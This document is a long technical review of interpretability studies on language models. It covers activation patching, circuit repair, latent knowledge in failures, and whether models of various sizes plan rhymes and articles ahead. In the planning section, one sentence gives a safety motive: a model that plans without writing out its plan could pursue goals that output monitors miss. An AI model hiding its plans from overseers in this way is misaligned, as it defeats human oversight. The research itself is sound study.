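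Copying activations between models of the same shape requires no map, especially if one is a finetuned version of the other and their internal encodings are still similar. But the resulting mixture can behave like neither model. In one experiment in *Represented but misread* (2026), copying activations from a finetuned model moved the base model's score to −0.48, although the finetuned model scored −0.04. Such a result cannot show that the copied activations account for the original difference between the models.

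### Repairing GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used a circuit known from GPT-2 Small to find and repair a fault in the larger GPT-2 Medium. The circuit performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" when both names have appeared earlier. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. "Inhibition" heads then steer later "mover" heads away from John, so the mover heads attend to Mary and copy her name. GPT-2 Medium has the same circuit, along with a "negative mover" head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

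GPT-2 Medium did much worse on a second task. The prompt listed three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one. The model always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues traced this circuit and found that 25 of its 32 most important heads also belonged to the first circuit. The main difference was that "content gatherer" heads signalled to the mover heads which object the question was about, while the inhibition heads didn't help. Preventing three content gatherers from attending to the question lowered accuracy to 35%, close to chance for three colours. The same intervention on randomly chosen heads left accuracy at about 50%.

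The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours, including the right one. The negative mover head mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, where it had little effect. Merullo and colleagues made three inhibition heads and the negative mover head divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
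| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The combined intervention caused no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads' attention to the wrong colours. The 78.1% figure is therefore unsurprising, since a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to will help if it attends to wrong answers.

The result for the inhibition heads is more informative because these heads work mainly through other heads. After the repair, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Both changes are expected from how the original circuit works. The experiment therefore shows that the later part of the circuit works when given a suitable signal, but not that GPT-2 Medium could produce that signal itself.

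Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model identifies the object too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may act before the necessary information is available. A deeper model might have similar heads in later layers. Ablating inhibition heads in a larger model that solves the colour task could test this.

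### When the intervention supplies the answer

A repair is weak evidence about a mechanism if the intervention inserts the answer itself. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) copied activations from an English multiple-choice question, which the model answered correctly, into a version in another language that it got wrong. If this repaired the answer, the activations could have supplied either the question's meaning, which the model lacked in the second language, or just the letter of the answer. For one French question, copying from an unrelated English question whose answer was also B repaired the answer too. The paper therefore measured how much more often the matching question changed the answer than the unrelated one did.

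In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied wrong answers to factual questions, including cases in which the right answer could be read from the model's middle layers. They gave each model 500 questions and counted a failure when the first token of the right answer was not the highest-scoring word or number. In five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, a trained probe picked the right answer over similar alternatives in 25.1% to 27.7% of the failures, compared with 11.5% to 13.5% for a probe trained on random labels.

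To repair a failure, they edited the state that the model converts into logits. The "support" for an answer is how far this state points in the direction that raises the logit of the answer's first token. The edit set the support to the median level among the model's own successes:

edited state = original state + (median support − current support) × answer direction

This edit made the right first token rank first in 47.0% of failures in the smallest model, 56.9% in the 1.7B model, 75.1% in the 4B, 73.2% in the 8B and 85.4% in the 14B. In many of the failures it did not repair, the original wrong token still had a higher logit than the right one, which Ruscio and Thompson could calculate before making the edit. This happened in 50.7% of failures in the smallest model and 14.3% in the largest.

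A correct first token often did not lead to a correct full answer. When the models continued writing after the edit, the full answer was correct in 20.7% to 37.1% of failures, depending on the model. A control that made no edit and only blocked answers from starting with punctuation or anything else that wasn't a word or number corrected 1.5% to 5.0%. Both ranges are percentages of all failures, including those without a decodable answer.

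When the right answer could be decoded from the middle layers, the edit recovered it 8 to 31 percentage points less often than in other failures where the right token was about equally far behind, although the difference was clear in only three of the five models. Being able to decode an answer from the middle layers therefore does not mean that the model was close to giving it.

These results also do not identify what the small models lacked. The edit uses the right answer, and a strong enough push towards any token will make it the model's top prediction. In Llama 3.2 1B, setting the support to the 25th percentile of successes repaired 31.9% of first tokens, while setting it to the 75th percentile repaired 96.5%. The targets and the set of failed questions also differ between models, so the rise from 47.0% to 85.4% does not measure a single deficit shrinking with size.

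A second experiment copied activations between prompts instead of inserting an answer direction. For each of the five models, the researchers found 60 pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, where one prompt succeeded and the other failed. About three-quarters of the way through the layers, they copied the residual stream at the final position from the successful prompt into the failing one. This corrected 66.7% to 90.0% of first tokens, compared with 0% to 23.3% when the copied activations came from a prompt that asked a different question. The copied activations evidently carried information about the particular fact, but they may already have contained the answer, so the experiment does not show where the failing run went wrong.

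### A donor with more examples

A model can also be its own donor when it succeeds on an easier version of the prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) applied this to patterns of three arbitrary words. The third word repeats the first in ABA patterns and the second in ABB patterns. The model sees complete examples and then has to finish a new one. Gemma 2 2B completed ABA patterns correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten.

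Earlier research had described a three-stage circuit for this task. Abstraction heads represent the words by their roles in the pattern, induction heads predict the next role, and retrieval heads fetch the word with that role. These induction heads differ from the ones that copy repeated tokens. Wessel found mostly the same heads in Gemma with one example as with ten, but their effects were up to eight times larger with ten.

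Wessel then copied the heads' outputs from a run with ten examples into runs with one example or none. The table gives accuracy on ABA patterns, in per cent:

| Model | Examples | No patch | All stages | Induction heads | Induction heads, donor with other words | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 1.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 16.5 | 87.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 |
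| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 2.5 | 72.0 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 59.5 | 94.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | 27.0 | 95.5 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 30.0 |

When Gemma had one example, patching all three stages closed about 86% of the gap to its performance with ten. Patching random heads did not have this effect. The donor with other words follows the same rule but contains none of the same words, so it tests whether the patch merely inserts the answer. In Llama, this donor worked as well as the original, so the induction heads seem to carry the rule itself. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3, where changing the donor removed nearly half of the improvement with one example. Patching retrieval heads alone also worked well with one example, and they may have carried the answer word.

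In the runs without examples, the prompt contains only the first two words of a pattern. It does not show which rule applies, so a low score is not a failure of reasoning. The donor supplied the missing rule. The same prompt tended to produce A with an ABA donor and B with an ABB donor, which shows that the model could apply whichever rule it received.

Wessel also averaged the outputs of 29 heads over successful ten-example runs, scaled up the average, and added it to Gemma's residual stream. This "function vector" raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also ablated the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%. The vector therefore supplies a signal that later heads still have to turn into a word. Combining the two interventions helps distinguish a repair that uses the circuit from one that bypasses it.

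Wessel's study shows that a model can score 17% and still contain most of the circuit it needs to score above 90%. The donor is not a larger model, so the study does not explain a performance gap between model sizes.

### Finetuning as a weaker restoring test

Finetuning, or further training on the task, changes a small model's weights and may create the mechanism. If the model succeeds after finetuning, that does not show that it already had a latent form of the ability.

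Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, finetuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on benchmarks including MMLU and GSM8K. Like Du and colleagues, they plotted accuracy against training loss and fitted a line that stays flat and then rises:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

Here B is the accuracy before the rise, A sets the slope, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Finetuning moved E to a higher loss, so weaker models began to succeed, and more finetuning data moved it further. The pattern was regular enough that, on four benchmarks, Snell and colleagues could use the 3B checkpoints alone to predict the loss at which improvement would begin without finetuning, to within 0.1 nats.

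They also tried limiting what finetuning could change. In rank-1 finetuning, the change to each weight matrix must be the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Rank-1 finetuning shifted E on MMLU about as much as full finetuning did. Prefix tuning, which trains a prefix to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, had almost no effect on E.

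The rank-1 result might mean that the mechanism was nearly complete, or that a small change to every layer built something new. The failure of prefix tuning is slight evidence that the models needed more than a better prompt. Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether finetuning speeds up an internal change or brings out an existing ability.

Comparing a model's circuit before and after finetuning can help show whether finetuning strengthened an existing mechanism. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) did this for entity tracking, which requires a model to track the properties of several things in a text. The base model's circuit was still present in three finetuned models and worked in the same way, though the finetuned circuits had some additional components. Patching activations between the models showed that finetuning had strengthened the existing mechanism. This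 is stronger evidence than a higher score, but it covers only one task.

### Necessary and readable, but not transferable

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether damage from ablating an attention head, together with a probe that can read the relevant operation from it, is enough to show that the head carries a computation. The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of task, including arithmetic, comparisons and calculations with times. Quirke found important heads by ablation, then tested whether their activations could carry an operation into a different prompt.

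In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to time calculations by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Probes could decode task information from these heads. When the most important head was ablated, restoring its activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results might suggest that this head signals whether to add or subtract.

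Quirke tested this by copying the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but in a control where both prompts had the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338. So the head seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add specifically. It is in the first layer, where Venkatesh also found a head that mattered for several tasks.

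None of the other heads or groups of heads in Quirke's main comparison clearly transferred an operation either, though the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method can detect some transferable signals. When Qwen's prompts did not specify an operation, adding a function vector raised success from 26.7% to 80.0%, but the same vector could not override an explicit instruction. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention did override the instruction in one of three training runs. The other two runs had not formed a strong enough signal to test the method. A failed transfer therefore does not prove that a head lacks the operation. The signal might also lie in MLPs or be spread across more heads than Quirke moved.

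## Planning ahead in language models: a worked comparison

A language model writes one token at a time, but the right token can depend on a word that comes later. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". A model that reliably puts "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "therapist" must have some information about the noun before it writes the article. Several groups have used such dependencies to test whether models plan ahead, and at what size they start.

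### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A result on one large model prompted the comparison across sizes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce such a line by improvising (writing whatever fits and finding a rhyme only at the end) or by choosing "rabbit" first and writing towards it.

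The researchers found evidence that Haiku planned the rhyme in advance. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed along with the rhyme. Across 25 poems, injecting a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot example, steering worked only at the line break.

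Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic has checked this result from end to end, because the model and its transcoder are proprietary. The Anthropic researchers also found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. A result from one model doesn't show whether smaller models lack the mechanism.

### Two conditions for planning

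Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their interest is partly in safety, since a model that plans without writing its plan down could work towards a goal that people monitoring its output would not notice. They define planning by two conditions, and both concern causes:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a later word, and this representation causes it to output that word somewhere beyond the next token.
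- **Backward planning:** the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for the later one.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", features for Austin might already be active at "Texas", and removing them might stop the model from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because "is" follows "Texas" whatever the capital is called. In "an accountant", the article depends on the noun, so the example can test for both forward and backward planning.

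The definition excludes evidence from probes alone. If a model always output 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its future tokens perfectly, though the task needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also tested real models by asking them to continue a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal. They trained a probe on activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear. For Qwen3 8B, the probe scored close to 0.6 on a measure that weights the four animals equally. But when they replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the output switched to that animal less than 10% of the time in every model they tested this way.

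### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The main test has 458 descriptions of professions and everyday things. The intended noun takes "a" in 353 of them and "an" in 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately. They put one completed example before each description to show the model the format.

All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never chose "an". The 4B and 8B models chose it for some of the items that required it, and scores rose smoothly with size. The 14B model got more than 80% of those items right.

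This is a thresholded metric, so a small model could give "an" a higher probability before "accountant" than before "therapist" and still score zero. The format may also have favoured "a", because Hanna and Ameisen drew the completed description at random from the same set of items, and about three-quarters of the time it would have contained "a". Post-training is a less likely explanation for the differences, since Alibaba used distillation in post-training for all five sizes. The base models showed a similar pattern, with somewhat higher scores on "an" from 1.7B upwards.

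### The right number after the wrong verb

A small model might choose the wrong article because it cannot predict which noun should follow. To separate this from a failure to plan, Hanna and Ameisen used a second task with 360 items, in which the later word is a number. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is 1". The two smallest models failed when the answer required "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and 14B models were always right.

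The researchers then supplied the verb and let the model fill in the number. Every model gave the right number every time when the verb was right. The smaller models almost always gave the right number even after a wrong verb, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could therefore do the subtraction, so their wrong verbs had some other cause.

The 14B and 32B models did much worse than the small ones in this control. When the researchers wrote "is" where "are" belonged, these models tended to answer "1", which agrees with the verb but is the wrong answer to the question. Judged by accuracy alone, the larger models would seem worse at subtraction.

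The control shows that a small model can compute the number by the time it has to write it, but not that it had already done so one token earlier, when it chose the verb. The control also works less well for articles. Given the right article, the smaller models produced the intended noun only moderately often, and a model that expected "bookkeeper" would be right to write "a".

### Features for the word to come

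Hanna and Ameisen traced transcoder features at the last word of the prompt, "is", to find out what the models represented before the article. They counted a feature as a planning feature for an item if it raised the logit of the planned word or its beginning, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. In the 14B model, features for accounting activated others that raised the logit of "an". The accounting features do not seem specific to planning, since they simply represent the word.

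Their number varied with both model size and success:

| Qwen3 model | Score on items that need "an" | Active planning features on those items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | zero | very few |
| 4B and 8B | intermediate, rising with size | many on correct answers, clearly fewer on wrong ones |
| 14B | above 80% | many on both, slightly fewer on wrong answers |

Hanna and Ameisen describe the circuits in the 4B and 8B models as nascent. These models often fail, but they have the same kind of features as the successful 14B model and use them when they succeed. The difference in counts suggests that the models often produce the wrong article because these features are not active enough. But this difference alone is only a correlation, since items with obscure nouns might activate fewer features and also be harder for other reasons.

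### Removing and strengthening the features

The interventions give better evidence. When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero on items that a model got right, the probability of the correct article fell. When they multiplied the features by five on items that it got wrong, that probability rose sharply. Both effects appeared almost entirely on items that need "an". If a model already favours "a", the features matter mainly when they have to overcome that preference.

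As a control, the researchers removed or strengthened the same number of randomly chosen active features at the same position. Removing them sometimes lowered performance, but strengthening them did not improve it. A large disturbance of the model therefore does not explain the repair.

A subtler objection is that the repair might work without planning. Each feature adds a direction to the residual stream, and the direction for "accountant" might point partly towards "an". Strengthening the feature would then raise the logit of "an" even if no other part of the model used it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, which left only their direct effect on the logits. Removing the planning features now did less damage, and strengthening them lowered performance as often as it raised it. Most of the benefit must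 therefore pass through other features, including those that promote "a" or "an".

In unrelated children's stories, by contrast, strengthening the same features often led the models to produce the planned word, but seldom with an article in front of it. The features evidently promote the noun in many contexts and affect the article only where the sentence needs one.

For the 4B and 8B models, these results come close to a complete restoring test. The later parts of the circuit must already work, because they produce the right article when the planning features are strong enough. The test is less informative for the two smallest models, which had very few active planning features to strengthen. Those models might lack the features, or their transcoders might have missed them.

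Differences in transcoder quality can confound comparisons by model size. Jacopin steered rhyme features in small open models using several transcoders, and the best effects differed by more than six orders of magnitude. The differences followed the transcoder more closely than the model. With transcoders of the same width and type, steering worked slightly better in Qwen3 0.6B than in the 1.7B model. All the effects in that comparison were too weak to change the text, so they are little evidence of which model plans better, but they do show that a feature count depends partly on the transcoder.

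### Other languages and grammatical choices

The number task gave similar results to the article task. Removing or strengthening features for the number changed the choice of "is", and most of the effect was again indirect. It is hard to believe that a model treats "is 1 dog left" as a single multi-token unit, though it could conceivably treat "an accountant" that way.

The results in Spanish were much weaker. The models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun they had not yet written, and none got more than 60% of the "la" items right. The researchers found few planning features, and intervening on them had little effect. They suggest that Qwen3 is weaker in Spanish than in English and Chinese.

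Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "three loaves of bread", and the noun determines which one to use. For ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. Larger models generally switched to the other sentence's measure word more often, with the rate rising from 20% to 52.2%. About half of this effect was direct, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Because the test used only ten sentences, it mainly shows that the effect is not confined to English.

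### Couplets without much preparation

In all these tasks the model has to plan only one or two tokens ahead. To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen returned to couplets. Qwen3 32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each model wrote a second line for each. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% counting near-rhymes that share only a vowel.

In the larger models, most of the computation for rhyming happens near the end of the second line. The models show little sign of a plan when they start that line. As they approach its end, features that signal a nearby line ending become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads copy features for its final sound, and these raise the logits of rhyming words. Strengthening the line-ending features early in the second line made models above 0.6B rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Suppressing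 the features made these models rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets they had originally rhymed correctly.

To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound features at the end of the first line, multiplying those for the original sound by −3 and adding those for a different sound at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning because a representation in the first line causes the choice of a word several tokens later.

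Backward planning requires the words before the new rhyme to lead to it. The researchers took the steered second line and the original one, removed the last word from each, and had the model complete both while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from that line, but it produced it about equally often from both. In the 8B and 14B models, steering changed the earlier words more than random sampling would, but these changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

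This negative result has some weaknesses. The rule for identifying sound features missed many of them, so the original rhyme may have retained some influence. The continued steering may also have been strong enough to hide a modest contribution from the words themselves. The results for the larger models did lean slightly towards backward planning.

The models also showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets that ended with "in the night", a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like this while the models continued children's stories. Larger models more often adapted the text to the chosen word, for example by writing "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and prepared for it.

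### Rhyme information at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets without using transcoders, which let them test 14 models from three families: Qwen3 up to 32B, Gemma 3 up to 27B and Llama 3 up to 70B. They focused on the line break, where Haiku's planning features had been active.

They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word the model would write, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. For each model, they compared a probe at the line break with one at the first token of the second line and recorded the largest accuracy difference at any layer. In Gemma 3, this difference rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the 95% interval included zero for every model up to 8B but was clearly above zero for the largest model in each family. Information about the rhyme thus becomes more concentrated at the line break as models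 grow.

They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. One prompt contained the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and a second prompt ended the line with "fear" instead. They patched activations from the second prompt into the first and counted how often the model rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the new line was "and hoped that someone would appear".

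In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30. The effect of patching the line break rose around the same layer and peaked at layer 33, where the patch produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). No other model showed a clear effect at the line break in any layer.

Ma and Rui also patched each position in all layers at once. The table gives the percentage of completions with the other rhyme:

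| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

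Patching the last word at every layer has nearly the same effect as changing the word in the prompt, so the first column mostly measures how well a model rhymes. Qwen3 0.6B hardly responds to a different rhyme word, so the lack of a clear effect at the line break, in the second column, is little evidence of where it stores a plan. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 70B respond strongly to patching the word but not to patching the line break, which is much better evidence that they don't use the information at the line break.

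Both figures are high for Gemma 3 27B because the line break gets its information about the rhyme from the last word. Replacing the word at every layer therefore also changes the information that reaches the line break.

### Five attention heads, five prompt pairs

Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma 3 27B to a few attention heads. Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word, and patched the top ones together. Patching three or fewer heads did almost nothing, but patching five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time.

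A stricter version of the experiment tested only the path from the last word through these heads. The researchers changed only the last word's activations, recorded what the five heads then wrote to the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The model produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the 63% achieved by replacing everything at the line break. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did heads that attend to the comma. Adding more of the ranked heads eventually lowered the rate, to 32% with fifteen heads.

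All the patching results come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each pair. Completions for the same pair are not independent, so Ma and Rui calculated the interval around 0.63 by resampling the pairs. The rates for single pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Five pairs are too few to estimate the interval well, and it does not account for choosing the best of 62 layers. The 90% figure is even less certain, because it is a ratio of two rates, each estimated from five pairs, and its interval extends past 100%.

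A larger test by Ma and Rui makes the contrast between models more convincing. They calculated the average differences in activations between lines with different rhymes, using ten rhyme sounds and 100 prompts for each, and added these differences to the activations to steer the models toward a chosen rhyme. Steering at the line break produced that rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B, but had no clear effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B.

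### Different tests of planning

The two studies have five Qwen3 models in common and mostly agree on how those models rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, and Ma and Rui could change it by intervening at the last word of that line. Neither study found that these models plan the whole second line at the line break. The models seem to store the rhyme sound at the word that introduced it and retrieve it when they produce the rhyming word.

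Whether Qwen3 plans depends on the definition of planning. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the 14B model plans both forwards and backwards when it writes "an accountant", but mostly only forwards in couplets. Ma and Rui require activations at an earlier position to affect the rhyme, and they look for this effect at the line break. They don't test whether the words between the line break and the rhyme prepare for it, so their result for Gemma 3 27B is not evidence of backward planning.

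In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use definitions close to Hanna and Ameisen's but report planning in all 23 models they tested, from 1B to 32B parameters. For couplets, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have contained some preparation for the rhyme. This test requires less than Hanna and Ameisen's, because a model could pass by preparing only the last few words, such as "in the night". The two results are compatible if models plan short phrases but seldom whole lines.

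The studies' results on articles also seem to conflict. When Maar and colleagues steered models towards a different noun while the models were processing a question, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted in every model, including those with 1 billion parameters. But they measured a change in how often models chose each article, which can occur even if a model doesn't rank the right article first on every item. Their prompts were also easier, since they included one example with "a" and one with "an", and the researchers had selected nouns that small models could usually predict.

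### Size, family and unused information

Size alone does not determine whether a model uses the line break. Within Gemma 3, the effect appears somewhere between 12B and 27B, but Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B do not show it. Maar and colleagues found strong steering effects at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and in the older Gemma 2 9B, though the larger Gemma 3 12B lacks them.

The smallest Gemma 2 model appears to lack the mechanism too. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break in one poem with those from the other. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 completions, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so the model had stored something about the word there but did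 not use it to choose the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) likewise found that Gemma 2 2B improvises on a poem for which Haiku plans.

Size may therefore matter within the Gemma families, but something about Gemma must matter as well. Tokenization is one candidate, since Gemma 3 has separate tokens for a comma and the line break that follows it, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one. Tokenization cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text in the same way. The families also differ in training data, architecture and use of distillation, and one positive model among 14 is not enough to separate the effects of these factors.

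Even Gemma 3 27B can use either the line break or the last word to plan a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked the model from attending to just one of them, it still rhymed and prepared its lines well. Rhyming collapsed only when they blocked both, and the lines were best prepared when both were available. So although replacing the activations at the line break is enough to change the rhyme, the model can manage without them, much as it could if it had a backup head.

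Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such mechanisms might appear late because planning is hard to learn. A model must learn both to represent the later word and to prepare for it in each kind of sentence. During training, the model also sees the correct earlier words whatever it predicts, so failing to predict "an" does not spoil its prediction of "accountant". A model may first learn easier ways to reduce its loss. But some mechanisms for deciding what comes next do not require a large model. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found the attention heads that guide Qwen3-VL models through the objects in an image at every model size from 2B to 32B.

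The restoring tests suggest two different reasons why a model may not use information it stores. In Qwen3 4B and 8B, strengthening the features for "accountant" often produces the right article, so the rest of the circuit is in place and the features are too weak. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, adding rhyme information at the line break leaves the rhyme unchanged, although a probe can decode the rhyme there. Later layers in these models probably don't use that position to choose the rhyme, because the last word already provides the necessary information.

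## Comparisons in which small models also succeed

Small and large models differ internally in many ways whatever the task, so comparing a small model that fails with a large one that succeeds cannot separate these differences from the one that explains the failure. Comparing models of several sizes that all succeed provides a control. If Pythia 160M and Pythia 2.8B can both do a task, the differences between their circuits are not needed for success, so finding the same kind of difference between a failing model and a successful one is weak evidence about the cause of the failure.

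### Four simple tasks in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They repeated the search at checkpoints throughout training. The last column of the table gives the correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit.

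| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he | 0.6 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number from 33 to 99 | 0.9 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are | 0.72 |

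The behavioural tests also covered the 6.9B and 12B models, but searching those for circuits would have taken too much computation. By the end of training, all the models except the 70M performed about equally well on each task. The 70M model never learned indirect object identification.

Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, using at most 5% of the connections between the model's components. If the full model's logit difference is 4, for example, the circuit's must be at least 3.2. They first estimated how much each connection matters. Then they kept the most important connections and replaced the activations on all the others with activations from a prompt that calls for a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

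Unlike a fixed budget of features, this criterion lets each model's circuit be as large as necessary, but it works only for models that succeed. If a model's logit difference is 0.1, a circuit needs to reach only 0.08, which it might do by chance. Tigges and colleagues therefore warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful.

### What stays the same across sizes

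The researchers worked out the algorithm for indirect object identification in Pythia 160M and then checked for it in the larger models. The algorithm has broadly the same three steps as in GPT-2 Medium: some heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads away from it, and the name movers copy the other name. In Pythia, induction heads perform the first step, along with duplicate-token heads in most of the models. In the last step, copy suppression heads also lower the logit of the repeated name.

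For each step, Tigges and colleagues calculated how much of the effect of all heads came from heads of the expected types. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in every model from 160M to 2.8B. The circuits therefore share a broad outline, but at some steps heads with no known role could account for almost half of the effect. The circuits also differ in some details, since the 160M circuit has no duplicate-token heads.

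The important heads formed after similar amounts of training. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion, out of 300 billion. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks faster. On indirect object identification, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at closer to the 160M model's pace. Tigges and colleagues note that, because all Pythia models train on the same data, this fits the quantization model, in which models learn the most frequently useful skills first.

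Individual heads were less stable than the algorithm, though performance hardly changed as their roles shifted. In the 160M model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost this function late in training as another head took it over.

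These results depend on the tasks. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks simple enough for even the smaller models, and such tasks may have only one easy solution. They think harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms, could well show different trends. The results therefore show what size alone changes in a circuit for an easy task, but they don't show that a large model does a hard task with a bigger version of a small model's circuit.

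### The same size, different families

All of this evidence comes from one suite. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* instead holds size roughly constant and compares three families on indirect object identification. The third model, OLMoE, has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. All three models gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts. The table shows how removing different types of head changed accuracy, in percentage points:

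| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
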